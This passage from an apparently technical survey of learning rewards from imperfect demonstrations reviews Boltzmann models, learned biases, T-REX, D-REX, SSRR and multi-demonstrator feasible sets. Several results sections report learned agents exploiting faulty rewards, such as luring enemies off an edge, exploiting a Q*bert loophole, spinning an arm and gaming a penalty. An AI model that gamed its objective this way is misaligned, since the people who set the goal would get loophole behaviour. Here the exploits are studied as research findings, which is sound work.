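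A budget can also differ between people. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, describe an agent that prefers an orange star to a blue one but goes to the blue star when the way to the orange one is hard to work out. A Boltzmann model cannot explain this, because its probabilities depend on how good an action is and not on how hard it is to discover that. Their model gives each person, or group of people, a probability distribution over budgets β:

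P(a | s) = Σ p(β | person) · π(a | s; R, β)

Here π is a planning algorithm stopped after β steps. If the algorithm improves its answer step by step, the learner can compute π efficiently for all the budgets it considers, because a run with the largest budget also produces the answers for the smaller ones.

In simulated mazes with five exits, this model predicted 44% of an agent's next moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. The first model recovered the budgets almost perfectly, so Jacob and colleagues attribute its remaining errors to the inferred rewards. The test favoured this model because they had generated the data with the same planning model.

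The gain was far smaller with people. In chess, the model predicted 44.17% of moves when it grouped players by rating, compared with 43.77% for an alternative that fitted how much players relied on search. The model was not clearly better in a game where one player describes a colour to another. The inferred chess budgets rose with players' ratings and with the time allowed per move, which suggests they measure something real. However, everyone in the chess data wanted to win, so the test did not require inferring unknown goals.

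### When the assumed bias is the wrong one

Each of these methods requires a researcher to decide what kind of mistake the demonstrator makes. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. A learner that assumes hyperbolic discounting may wrongly conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and could delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

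Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measured how sensitive their method is to such errors. It inferred the right goal in 73% of maze problems when its assumptions about the agent were correct, but in only 53% when the agent gave up searching much sooner than assumed. In a task of stacking lettered blocks, a wrong assumption about how the agent judged its distance from the goal lowered accuracy from 87% to 43%. Part of the drop came from the agents' more erratic behaviour, which is harder to interpret under any model. Accuracy rose to 90% in the maze when the agent judged distances better than assumed. On demonstrations from five people, accuracy was 79% in the maze and 73% with the blocks, although nobody knew how they planned.

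A biased person's choices can reveal more about their preferences than a rational person's would, if the learner correctly identifies the bias. *Human irrationality* describes a case with two rewards near a hole. A rational person walks away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the learner can't tell from that choice which reward they prefer. The learner can tell with an optimist, who takes the risk and heads for the larger reward.

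### Learning the planner from data

Shah and colleagues asked whether a learner could learn the demonstrator's planner from data instead of assuming a particular bias. They used a neural network whose structure imitates value iteration, a standard planning algorithm that repeatedly updates each state's value from the values of neighbouring states. Because the network is differentiable, the learner can adjust either the planner or the rewards, holding the other fixed, until the network's output matches the demonstrations.

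By Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, this cannot work without further assumptions. Shah and colleagues assume throughout that the demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments, and add one of two others:

- The learner knows the reward in some tasks. It trains the planner on those tasks, then holds it fixed and infers the rewards in the others.
- The demonstrator is close to optimal. The learner first trains the planner to imitate a simulated optimal agent, infers rewards with that planner, and then adjusts the planner and the rewards together.

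The experiments tested both methods on random grids of 14 by 14 cells, seven of which carried a reward or penalty. Of six simulated demonstrators, one planned optimally, two discounted hyperbolically (one naive, one sophisticated), one looked only a short distance ahead, one overestimated the chance of slipping, and one underestimated it. Six more planned in the same ways but chose actions with Boltzmann noise. Each method had 8,000 demonstrations. With the first assumption, 7,000 of these came with known rewards.

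The score is the true reward earned by planning optimally for the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. These are the averages for each group of six demonstrators:

| Planner used for inference | Without random errors | With random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Neural, assumes optimal behaviour | 87% | 47% |
| Neural, assumes Boltzmann-rational behaviour | 75% | 85% |
| Neural, learned from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
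| Neural, learned from a near-optimal start | 87% | 86% |
| Exact, assumes optimal behaviour | 96% | 48% |

Among the neural planners, learning the bias worked about as well as the better of the two fixed assumptions, or somewhat better, which is useful if nobody knows which assumption is right. But using a neural network as the planner reduced performance. With an optimal demonstrator, an exact planner scored 98.1%, while the planner learned from known rewards scored 86.9%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias.

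The averages support that conclusion only for demonstrators without random errors. For them, the exact planner beat both learned planners every time, even though it ignored every bias. When the demonstrators also made random errors, it did far worse on average. The comparison does not include an exact planner that allows for random errors, which would be the natural baseline for the learned planners. The scoring is also lenient towards systematic bias, because a learner that identifies the best cell can do well by going there and staying, even if it is very wrong about the rest of the grid.

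The near-optimal start was essential for inferring rewards, because training the planner and the rewards together without it scored only 2.6%. Yet the version without it was the best at predicting behaviour. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls and kept the rewards, it predicted 72% of an optimal demonstrator's actions, against 64% for the version with the near-optimal start. The exact planner predicted only 26%, although its inferred rewards scored 98.1%. These results closely match Christiano's warning that a good model of someone's behaviour need not contain a good model of what they want.

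### Fitting these models to people and language models

Most newer studies of people still measure how well a method predicts behavior. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) lets the planning horizon change from moment to moment. It trains several policies on one shared reward. Each policy adds up that reward over a different number of steps and estimates the reward from later steps. A separate network learns how much weight to give each policy in each state.

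The study fitted the model to 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. On held-out episodes, the model predicted 65% of the actions on the road and 72% on the highway, compared with 55% and 63% for a standard IRL method. The inferred planning horizons correlated with self-reported anxiety and impulsiveness. But the learned reward was consistent with the standard method's, so the study does not show that modelling foresight corrected a mistaken reward.

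Other recent studies concern demonstrators' attention. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), researchers simulated 100 drives by a driver with limited attention, then fitted rewards, noise and a discount rate to those drives while assuming the driver had full attention. Even the best fit did not capture the driver's behaviour. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) handles uneven attention by pointing out features the person neglected and then collecting new demonstrations. It gives the earlier and later demonstrations separate rationality settings because a person who overlooked a feature at first may still care about it.

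Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) apply the same idea to language models in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They instructed the models to adopt 24 personas that differed in how much they cared about their own payoff, other players' payoffs, equality and the environment. The models then played three games in which these concerns conflict. Besides the preferences, the researchers fitted a discount factor, the probability of looking only one step ahead, and tendencies to choose inconsistently, repeat earlier actions or act at random. If they had fitted only the preferences, a model that failed to foresee the consequences of its choices could have appeared selfish.

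Fitting preferences and decision errors together predicted new choices better than assuming optimal planning, and a fit from one game helped somewhat to predict choices in the others. Preferences measured with 15 standard tests from behavioural economics did not consistently predict play. Each persona also had an intended set of priorities to compare with the inferred ones, which studies of people usually lack. The two broadly agreed, but the inferred weights varied with the concern, the language model and the game. This could mean that a model did not fully adopt its persona or that the inference was wrong, and it is impossible to tell which from the choices alone.

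## Learning a reward from ranked demonstrations

Modelling a demonstrator's beliefs and planning helps only if the researcher has correctly guessed what kind of mistake the demonstrator makes. Ranking the demonstrations removes the need to guess. People who cannot carry a cup without spilling can usually still tell which of two attempts went better, and a learner can use that judgement without a model of why both fell short.

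Suppose the coffee user makes three attempts that spill 90%, 80% and 70% of the coffee, and ranks them from worst to best. Standard IRL looks for a reward that makes spilling this much a good choice. A learner that uses the ranking looks for a reward that rises from the first attempt to the third. If it assumes the reward is linear in the amount spilled, smaller spills must get a higher reward, so a full cup gets the highest, even though the user never demonstrated one.

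The learner goes beyond the best attempt because the reward is a straight line. A reward that peaks at 70% and falls on either side fits the ranking equally well, but a learner trained on it would spill as much as the user. Every method of this kind therefore depends on how its reward function behaves outside the range of the recordings.

### From a ranking to a policy

Brown and colleagues turned this idea into a method called Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation (T-REX) in 2019. It has four steps:

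1. Someone ranks the recorded trajectories from worst to best. Twelve recordings give 66 pairs.
2. The learner repeatedly picks a pair, cuts a short stretch from each trajectory, and labels the stretch from the higher-ranked trajectory as the better one.
3. It trains a neural network that gives each state a reward r̂(s), so that the better stretches have higher totals.
4. It uses reinforcement learning to train a policy on r̂.

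The third step minimises the pairwise logistic loss

L = −Σ log [ exp(R̂(τⱼ)) / (exp(R̂(τᵢ)) + exp(R̂(τⱼ))) ]

where R̂(τ) is the total of r̂(s) over the states in stretch τ, and the sum runs over the pairs in which τⱼ ranks above τᵢ. The fraction is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 and a choice set of exactly two options. If the network gives the better stretch a total of 3 and the worse one 2, the fraction is 73% and the pair adds 0.31 to the loss. With the totals reversed, the pair adds 1.31.

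This loss penalises constant rewards, which are useless but always fit the demonstrations in standard IRL. A constant reward gives two stretches of demonstration of equal length the same total, so it cannot rank one above the other.

Cutting the trajectories into segments produces thousands of training pairs from a dozen recordings. Some of the pairs are labeled wrongly, because a poor run can contain a good moment. To reduce these errors, Brown and colleagues required, in most of the video games they tested, that the segment from the better run start no earlier than the segment from the worse one. This rule also adds an assumption about the task, because it encourages rewards that rise as the game progresses.

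### Results against the best demonstration

Most of the demonstrators were reinforcement learning agents that Brown and colleagues had stopped early in training. Three of these agents controlled simulated robots that had to move forward as fast as possible. From the worst recordings, T-REX trained a two-legged runner that covered 46.9 units of distance, compared with 12.5 for the best demonstration in that set. A one-legged hopper covered 15.1 instead of 3.7, close to the 15.9 that an agent reached when it trained on the true reward. The researchers added a standard penalty for joint effort to the learned reward, but confirmed that the penalty alone did not make a robot walk.

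The method did worse with a four-legged robot. T-REX was given the 40 worst recordings, the best of which covered 54.6 units, but the robot trained with it covered only 7.3 units. The learned reward correlated less well with the true one on this task than on the other two.

Brown and colleagues also tested eight Atari video games, with the score hidden from the reward network. In a second experiment, they replaced the true ranking with the majority vote of crowd workers who watched pairs of videos:

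| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, crowd ranking | Pairs the crowd ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63% |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88% |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0 | 59% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 3 | 78% |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 80% |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 76% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80% |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 85% |

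With the true ranking of the demonstrations, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. The comparison uses the average score from the best of three training runs for each game, and a user who did not know the true score could not have picked that run.

The learner sometimes scored highly without having found the right reward. In Q*bert, the learned reward predicted the scores of good play poorly, and the policy earned its points by repeatedly luring an enemy over an edge, which no demonstration had shown. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games over winning ones.

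T-REX also used recordings of human beginners, ranked by their true scores. It outscored the best recording in three of five games but failed in Ms Pacman and scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge. Both of these games, like Hero, involve navigating a maze while pursuing several aims. *SPLASH!* (2025), which develops a ranking method for long adversarial tasks, suggests that different sections of a long game are hard to compare.

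### Wrong rankings and rankings from practice

To measure the effect of errors, Brown and colleagues swapped neighbouring trajectories in the hopper's ranking. T-REX tolerated about 15% of pairs being in the wrong order. The crowd workers made more mistakes than that in most games, yet the learned policies still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight. On Beam Rider, T-REX did as well as with the true ranking even though 37% of the labels were wrong, but on Enduro it failed with 41% wrong. A designer therefore cannot treat any single error rate as safe.

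A learner may not need anyone to rank the recordings if the demonstrator improves over time. Brown and colleagues sorted the robots' recordings by when the agent produced them during training and assumed that later ones were better. The runner and the hopper still beat the best demonstration at all three levels of demonstration quality, and the four-legged robot failed on the same set of demonstrations as before. However, the agent improved because it was training on the true reward, whereas a person's later attempts might be worse because they are tired, or different because they have changed their mind about the task.

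Rankings can also come from ratings of single trajectories. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, train a reward on labels such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". In simulated robot tasks, with ratings from people and from simulated raters, their method matched or beat earlier methods that learn from ratings or pairwise comparisons. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, the method's set of solutions is complete and as small as possible, which earlier rating methods did not guarantee.

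### Two features that always change together

Even a perfect ranking can leave the reward open. Suppose the coffee user's control makes the cup tip further when the arm moves faster, so spillage and speed rise together. The reward is a weighted sum of the two, with spillage measured in tenths of a cup and speed on a scale from 1 to 10. The first three rows below are the user's ranked attempts, and the last two are things only the robot can do. The last two columns give the returns under two different rewards:

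| Run | Spillage | Speed | Spillage −2, speed +1 | Spillage +1, speed −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst attempt | 9 | 9 | −9 | −9 |
| Middle attempt | 8 | 8 | −8 | −8 |
| Best attempt | 7 | 7 | −7 | −7 |
| Fast, with a full cup | 0 | 10 | 10 | −20 |
| Slow, with an empty cup | 10 | 1 | −19 | 8 |

If spillage were the only feature, the ranking would imply that its weight is negative. With both features, it implies only that the two weights sum to less than zero. A user who hates spills and likes speed would rank the attempts in the same order as one who likes spills and hates speed. If the learner picks the wrong reward, it empties the cup slowly and earns −19, much less than the demonstrator's −7.

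If the learner also knows that spillage matters more to the user than speed, the spillage weight must be negative, but the speed weight could still have either sign. More attempts through the same control would not help, because spillage and speed would still change together. The learner needs a comparison that separates them, such as one between a fast run and a slow run that both leave the cup full.

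In general, each ranked pair of trajectories constrains the reward weights by one linear inequality. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) shows that each additional random inequality removes about half of the remaining wrong rewards, so seven would remove about 99%. The user's second comparison removes none, because it gives the same inequality as the first. Kim and colleagues prove that, for some datasets, every reward that minimizes the T-REX loss has a constant error.

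### Using noise to produce the ranking

The same 2019 paper introduced Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation (D-REX), which needs demonstrations but doesn't need them ranked. The learner first clones the demonstrator. It then runs the clone many times at different values of η, the probability of replacing each action with a random one, and ranks runs with a higher η as worse. It then uses this ranking as in T-REX.

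This relies on the clone performing better than random behaviour and getting worse as η rises. Brown and colleagues support the second assumption with a simplified model. If each state has one best action among many, and the clone picks it with probability q, the noisy clone picks a wrong action with probability 1 − q(1 − η). With q = 0.6, this probability rises from 40% without noise to 70% at η = 0.5 and 100% at η = 1. The number of wrong actions is only a rough guide to the return, since some mistakes reduce it much more than others. But in two robot tasks and seven Atari games, the clone's average return fell almost steadily as η rose.

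D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of these nine tasks. The hopper's return rose from 1,168 to 2,072, and the runner's from 188 to 973. In Q*bert, the policy exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. Across the other Atari games, the average gain over the best demonstration was 39%. These figures again come from the best of three training runs.

Brown and colleagues also trained an agent that received one point for every moment it stayed in the game:

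| Game | Best demonstration | D-REX | Reward for staying in the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −10 | −5 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

D-REX did better than this agent in six of the seven games, so it had learned more than a bonus for survival. But the agent still beat the best demonstration in three games with a survival reward that contains no information about the demonstrator, so beating the demonstrator in those games is weak evidence that a learner has learned what the demonstrator wanted.

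The Atari experiments also used some knowledge of the task. The agent sometimes sat at the start screen collecting small rewards, so Brown and colleagues added recordings in which the player does nothing and ranked them last.

### A condition for beating the demonstrator

Brown and colleagues prove a condition under which a learned policy is certain to beat the demonstrator. The learned reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. The true reward may differ from it by some error in each state. The learner beats the average demonstration if

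J(π\*) − J(D) > ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖∞ / (1 − γ)

J is the expected return under the true reward, π\* is the best policy under that reward, and D is the set of demonstrations. ‖ε‖∞ is the largest error of the learned reward in any state. ε_Φ is the largest difference, across all features, between a feature's expected discounted total under π\* and its total under the learned policy.

The right-hand side limits how far the learned policy's return can fall below the best one, so the learner is certain to beat any demonstrator who falls further below it than that. With γ = 0.9, a largest error of 0.05 and ε_Φ = 0.5, the limit is 0.5 + 0.1/0.1 = 1.5. The learner is then certain to beat a demonstrator who is 3 below the best return, but it may not beat one who is only 1 below. For the same error in the learned reward, a worse demonstrator is easier to beat because there is more room for improvement.

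That holds only if the reward is equally accurate in both cases. Worse demonstrations usually show less of what good behaviour looks like, which may increase the error on the right-hand side. Nobody can check the condition without the true reward, so users can rely on it to understand when the approach can succeed, but not to confirm that it has.

The theorem does not require the demonstrator and the learner to have the same actions. A robot that can do more than its demonstrator can achieve a higher return, which widens the gap on the left. But the learned reward must also be accurate in states that only the robot can reach, and the demonstrations contain no information about those states.

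### How quickly noise does harm

D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, argue that this discards useful information. For three runs with different amounts of noise, they prove that minimising the loss puts the predicted return of the middle run halfway between the other two. Noise levels of 0%, 1% and 100% therefore lead to the same predicted returns as levels of 0%, 50% and 100%. The proof assumes the middle return can take any value. A network that has to fit many runs with one reward function has less freedom, so the effect may be weaker in practice.

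Chen and colleagues measured what noise actually does to trained agents in five Atari games and five robot tasks. An S-shaped curve described the results very well, although its position and steepness varied between environments:

σ(η) = c / (1 + exp(−k(η − x₀))) + y₀

Averaged over environments and agents, the curve explained 99.6% of the variation in return, compared with 81.2% for the relation that D-REX assumes.

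Their method, Self-Supervised Reward Regression (SSRR), estimates this curve without seeing the true reward. It first runs Fu, Luo and Levine's adversarial IRL on the demonstrations to get a rough reward and a policy. It then adds different amounts of noise to the policy, scores the noisy runs with the rough reward and fits the curve to these scores. Finally, it trains a new reward network so that each run's total reward matches the curve's value at that run's noise level. Chen and colleagues also added noise while training the rough reward to make it more reliable on noisy runs.

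They compared SSRR with D-REX on three simulated robots:

| Robot | Correlation with true reward, SSRR | Correlation, D-REX | Return relative to average demonstration, SSRR | Relative return, D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged runner | 0.94 | 0.85 | 263% | 149% |
| Hopper | 0.94 | −0.02 | 292% | 139% |
| Four-legged robot | 0.97 | 0.62 | 341% | 189% |

The curve accounted for only part of the improvement. When both methods used noisy runs of a cloned policy, as D-REX normally does, SSRR's correlation for the hopper was −0.05, no better than D-REX's. With SSRR's own noisy runs, D-REX reached 0.88 for the hopper but only 0.20 for the four-legged robot. The better runs therefore mattered most for the hopper, but the curve was essential for the four-legged robot.

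The returns also overstate how well both methods would work in practice. Chen and colleagues trained five reward functions with each method and kept the one that correlated best with the true reward. A user who has only demonstrations cannot select a reward function this way, because they don't have the true reward to compare against.

SSRR also taught a real robot arm a topspin stroke in table tennis from five weak demonstrations. The learned policy returned the ball successfully 75% of the time. Counting only successful strokes, the ball came back 32% faster than in the demonstrations and, by the researchers' measure, with 40% more topspin.

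If the rough reward misrepresents the task, a smooth curve fitted to its scores cannot correct the error. Noise can also be an uneven source of bad examples. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021), in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, point out that its effect depends on whether it occurs at a crucial moment, and that noisy runs may cover only some of the ways to do badly. They degraded trajectories more systematically and obtained rewards at least as accurate as SSRR's.

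### Rewards that rank correctly and still fail

A reward network can rank recordings it has never seen almost perfectly and still be disastrous to optimise. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed this in three simulated tasks. They added different amounts of noise to an expert policy, as D-REX does to a clone, but ranked the runs by their true reward. With more than 52,000 ranked pairs, the results were:

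| Task | Test pairs ranked correctly | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun very fast. Speed was slightly correlated with reward in the training data, and by spinning, the arm reached speeds far higher than any in that data. The learned reward gave this behaviour an average return of 45, compared with 3.4 for a policy trained on the true reward. The reinforcement learning had therefore worked as intended, and the learned reward was at fault.

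The feeding robot's spoon almost always approached the face from the front, so bringing it closer to the mouth also meant moving it further back. The network rewarded moving back, so the robot pushed the spoon towards and even behind the person's head. Tien and colleagues call this causal confusion, which occurs when a learned reward depends on something that accompanies success but does not cause it. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) compares it with a video game in which the coin is always on the right, so an agent may learn to run right instead of looking for the coin.

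Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions:

- Removing features that did not affect the true reward helped in the reaching task, but not in feeding, where the misleading feature was a relevant one.
- Errors in the rankings made the policies much worse while test accuracy stayed high. Some networks with 99.5% accuracy on validation data led to worse policies than others with 98.5%.
- When the network could not observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled its contents. Success fell from 97% to 4%, although a policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food.
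- More data and larger networks did not solve the scratching task. Performance improved greatly once the researchers gave the network a feature that recorded whether a scratch had taken place.

They also tried penalising the policy for leaving the region covered by the training data. The agent exploited the penalty as well, and performance became even worse.

Some newer methods change how the learner uses the reward. *TROFI* (2025) learns a T-REX reward from a ranked part of a dataset and uses it to label every state in the dataset. It then trains a policy with offline reinforcement learning, which uses only existing recordings. The reward network therefore only has to score recorded states, but the learner has less opportunity to discover new behaviour.

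Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, instead let the learner explore. Their method uses no ranking and estimates how likely each action is to come from an optimal policy. As the policy trains, the learner updates this estimate with its own new behaviour, so the estimate does not depend only on the original data. In simulated control tasks, the method outperformed the alternatives they tested, even when all the demonstrators were poor.

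### What noise reveals about a constrained demonstrator

Noise can help with a constrained demonstrator if it worsens the effect of the constraint. Random joystick errors tip the coffee cup further, so noisier runs spill more, and D-REX would correctly infer that spilling less is better. Whether it would also infer that a level cup is best depends on how the network extrapolates. In Jonnavittula and Losey's joystick study, noisier versions of the demonstrations were not enough on their own.

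On the grid, noise can suggest a preference that does not exist. Suppose the demonstrator has reward A, which does not penalise the centre, but has a restrictive joystick and always walks along the top edge and then down. A clone learns to go right whenever it can. With probability η, the learner replaces each action with a random choice between right and down. The share of runs that pass through the centre is then

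2 · (η/2) · (1 − η/2)

which is 0% without noise, 37.5% at η = 0.5 and 50% at η = 1. Every one of these runs returns 6 under reward A, so the noise has done no harm. D-REX nevertheless ranks the noisier runs lower and can conclude that the centre is bad. A learner with diagonal moves would then go around the centre and earn 7 instead of 8. This breaks D-REX's assumption that the clone is better than random, but the learner cannot detect that without knowing the reward.

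Other constraints apply equally at every noise level. If the demonstrator's controls don't allow diagonal steps and the learner adds noise only to those controls, no run contains a diagonal step, so the ranking provides no evidence about diagonal steps. Brown and colleagues suggest that a feature equally common at all noise levels probably does not affect the true reward, so the learner can ignore it. But when the demonstrator is constrained, the feature may be equally common because the interface never allowed it to change.

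Drawing the noise from the learner's full set of actions creates a different problem, because diagonal steps then appear only in the noisy runs, which D-REX ranks lower. If the reward can depend on the direction of movement, the learner may avoid diagonal steps, even though they would let it outperform the demonstrator.

D-REX also needs the demonstrator's actions for cloning, as *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. Brown and colleagues suggested cloning from states alone, so that a learner with different actions could find a more efficient policy. This would remove the need for matching actions, but the noisy runs would still be based on behaviour shaped by the constraint. The same is true of SSRR, which adds noise to a policy trained on the demonstrations.

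## Combining several imperfect demonstrators

A second demonstrator with different habits can reveal information about the reward that adding noise to one person's behaviour cannot. On the 3 by 3 grid, if a demonstrator always walks along the edges, the learner cannot distinguish reward A, which has no penalty for entering the centre, from reward B, which subtracts 5 for entering it. Suppose another person walks through the centre, and the learner knows that this person's return is never more than 2 below the best. The walk returns 6 under A, the same as the edge route, but only 1 under B, which is 5 below the best. The learner can therefore rule out B and conclude that the penalty for entering the centre is at most 2. If the learner can also move diagonally, its regret from acting on A is now at most 1, whereas before it could have been 4.

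### An optimal demonstrator and some weaker ones

Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, study the general form of this arrangement, in which one demonstrator is optimal and the learner knows an upper limit on how far each of the others falls short. Their example is a racing team that can record professionals, test drivers and juniors.

The optimal demonstrator's behaviour shows that the actions they never take are no better than the ones they do take, but not how much worse. The weaker demonstrators supply the missing limit. Let ζ(s, a) be the long-run value that someone loses by taking action a in state s instead of acting optimally. If demonstrator i falls short by at most ξᵢ, then from any starting state

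Σ dᵢ(s) · πᵢ(a | s) · ζ(s, a) ≤ ξᵢ

where dᵢ(s) is the expected discounted number of visits to s, πᵢ is the demonstrator's policy, and the sum runs over the actions that the optimal demonstrator never takes. A driver who takes a poor line through a bend five times (after discounting) and loses at most one second in total loses at most 0.2 seconds each time.

In the simplest case there are two actions with rewards between 0 and 1. The optimal demonstrator takes the first action, so its reward is at least as high as the second's. If a weaker demonstrator takes the second action and gets at most 0.2 less than the optimal reward, the two rewards differ by at most 0.2. This excludes 64% of the reward pairs consistent with the optimal demonstrator's choice, if all pairs count equally.

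A weaker demonstrator rules out no reward functions if they behave exactly like the optimal one, or if the limit on their loss is as large as the greatest possible loss. The most informative demonstrators behave differently from the optimal one but do nearly as well. However, a constant reward satisfies all the new constraints, because they only limit how bad an action can be.

The extra information also requires extra data. Poiani and colleagues assume that a researcher can pick any state and action, see where the action leads, and see what every demonstrator would do in that state. With n states and k actions, estimating the feasible set to accuracy η with failure probability δ can take a number of samples on the order of

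nk · (n + log(1/δ)) / (η² · (1 − γ)²)

even with only the optimal demonstrator. Weaker demonstrators can add a second requirement, on the order of

q² · n · log(1/δ) / (η² · p)

where p is the smallest probability with which they take any of their actions, and q is the largest ξᵢ divided by p. Since q itself contains 1/p, halving p multiplies this requirement by eight (the result holds only while q is below 1). A rare action is hard to estimate, and the limit on its cost depends on how often the demonstrator takes it. Sampling every state and action equally often is close to the best possible strategy when q is at most 1. Nobody can question a real racing driver about every state, so these figures describe the difficulty of the problem better than they describe a practical procedure.

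### Doing without the optimal demonstrator

Kim and colleagues don't require an optimal demonstrator. A policy's suboptimality gap under a reward is how much less return it earns than the best available policy. Given a declared maximum gap εₖ for each demonstrator k, a reward is feasible if each demonstrator's gap under it is at most εₖ.

The linear test for a single optimal demonstrator needs only one change. The conditions on v(s) stay, but the equation that made the demonstrator earn the best possible return becomes one inequality for each demonstrator:

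(1 − γ) · Σ μ₀(s) · v(s) − Σ r(s, a) · ρₖ(s, a) ≤ εₖ

where ρₖ is the demonstrator's occupancy measure. The same v serves for everyone, because the best possible return depends on the reward and not on who is demonstrating. Each demonstrator defines a set of feasible rewards, and the learner keeps the rewards that belong to all of these sets.

Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the intersection. It shrinks exactly when it contains a reward under which the new demonstrator's gap exceeds their declared maximum. Kim and colleagues also give a sufficient condition that is easier to check. Suppose the earlier demonstrators have tried m combinations of state and action, and the new one spends a share α of their time on combinations that none of them tried. The intersection is certain to shrink if the new demonstrator's declared maximum is below α/m.

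The proof uses a reward that gives 1/m to every state-action combination already tried and nothing to the rest. All earlier demonstrators are optimal under this reward, so it was in the set, but the new demonstrator loses α/m. With m = 50 and α = 0.2, a declared maximum loss below 0.004 removes this reward from the set. The threshold is this small because the rewards must sum to 1 over all states and actions.

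### Two shortcuts by hand

Suppose a walk has two places where a shortcut saves three minutes, and each minute lowers the return by 1. The learner knows this but not whether the walkers dislike either shortcut. Taking a shortcut they dislike also lowers the return by 10, so each shortcut changes the return by +3 if they don't dislike it and −7 if they do.

Two demonstrators share the same reward and in fact dislike neither shortcut. One knows only the first shortcut and takes it, and the other knows only the second and takes that. Each misses one useful shortcut and so falls 3 short of the best walk. The learner receives 3 as the maximum gap for both. These are the gaps under each candidate reward:

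| Candidate reward | Gap of the person who takes the first shortcut | Gap of the person who takes the second |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes neither | 3 | 3 |
| Dislikes the first | 10 | 0 |
| Dislikes the second | 0 | 10 |
| Dislikes both | 7 | 7 |

The first person's choice to take the first shortcut rules out the second and fourth rows, but leaves the learner unsure about the other shortcut. The second person's choice rules out the third row. Only "dislikes neither" remains, so the learner takes both shortcuts, a combination nobody demonstrated, and finishes three minutes ahead of either demonstrator. A learner that cloned the pooled recordings would take each shortcut half of the time and save only three minutes on average, the same as the demonstrators.

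The result depends on the maximum gap the designer allows. Any maximum from 3 up to just below 7 gives the same result. At 7, the learner can no longer rule out a dislike of both shortcuts, and at 10 it cannot rule out anything.

### Two ways to recover the right rewards

Kim and colleagues measure the remaining error as the most that the policy optimal under the true reward falls short of optimal under any reward in the intersection. If the error is zero, that policy is optimal under every reward in the intersection. They prove two upper bounds on the error, both of which require the declared maximums to be true.

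One applies when the demonstrators, or some mixture of them, come close to the optimal policy. Take any weighted average ρ of their occupancy measures and the same weighted average ε of their declared maximums. Then

error ≤ Σ |ρ(s, a) − ρ\*(s, a)| + ε

where ρ\* is the optimal occupancy measure. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so two policies whose occupancy measures differ by 0.1 in total cannot differ by more than 0.1 in return. If the mixture is that close and has an average maximum of 0.05, the error is at most 0.15. This says little about the two walkers, since any mixture of them often misses a shortcut.

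The coverage theorem does not need anyone to be close to optimal. Let r̃ be a wrong reward, meaning one under which the optimal policy has a gap above some tolerance δ, and let r′ be a reward under which the optimal policy really is optimal. Demonstrator k's gap under r̃ is then the sum of three terms:

- the optimal policy's gap under r̃
- Σ (r̃ − r′) · (ρ\* − ρₖ), which is how much more the optimal policy gains than the demonstrator when the reward changes from r′ to r̃
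- the demonstrator's gap under r′.

The sum exceeds the declared maximum if the middle term is not negative and the demonstrator's gap under r′ is within δ of that maximum. The learner then excludes r̃. If every wrong reward has such a demonstrator and a suitable r′, the error is at most δ. For example, if r̃ is "dislikes the second shortcut" and r′ is "dislikes neither", the terms for the person who takes the second shortcut are 7, 0 and 3, which add to the 10 in the table.

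Kim and colleagues show that a finite number of demonstrators can be enough to rule out infinitely many wrong rewards. The theorem requires the declared maximums to be nearly exact as well as true. If a maximum is too generous, the demonstrator can score badly under a wrong reward and still be within the limit, so the demonstration doesn't rule that reward out.

### Twenty portals

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals that serve as shortcuts. In one set-up, each demonstrator knew about only one portal, different for each, and otherwise walked as well as possible without portals. In another, the first demonstrator knew about one portal, the second knew about two, and so on, so the last was optimal. Each demonstrator provided 100 walks from random starting cells. They compared the method with maximum entropy IRL, which fitted one reward to all the walks.

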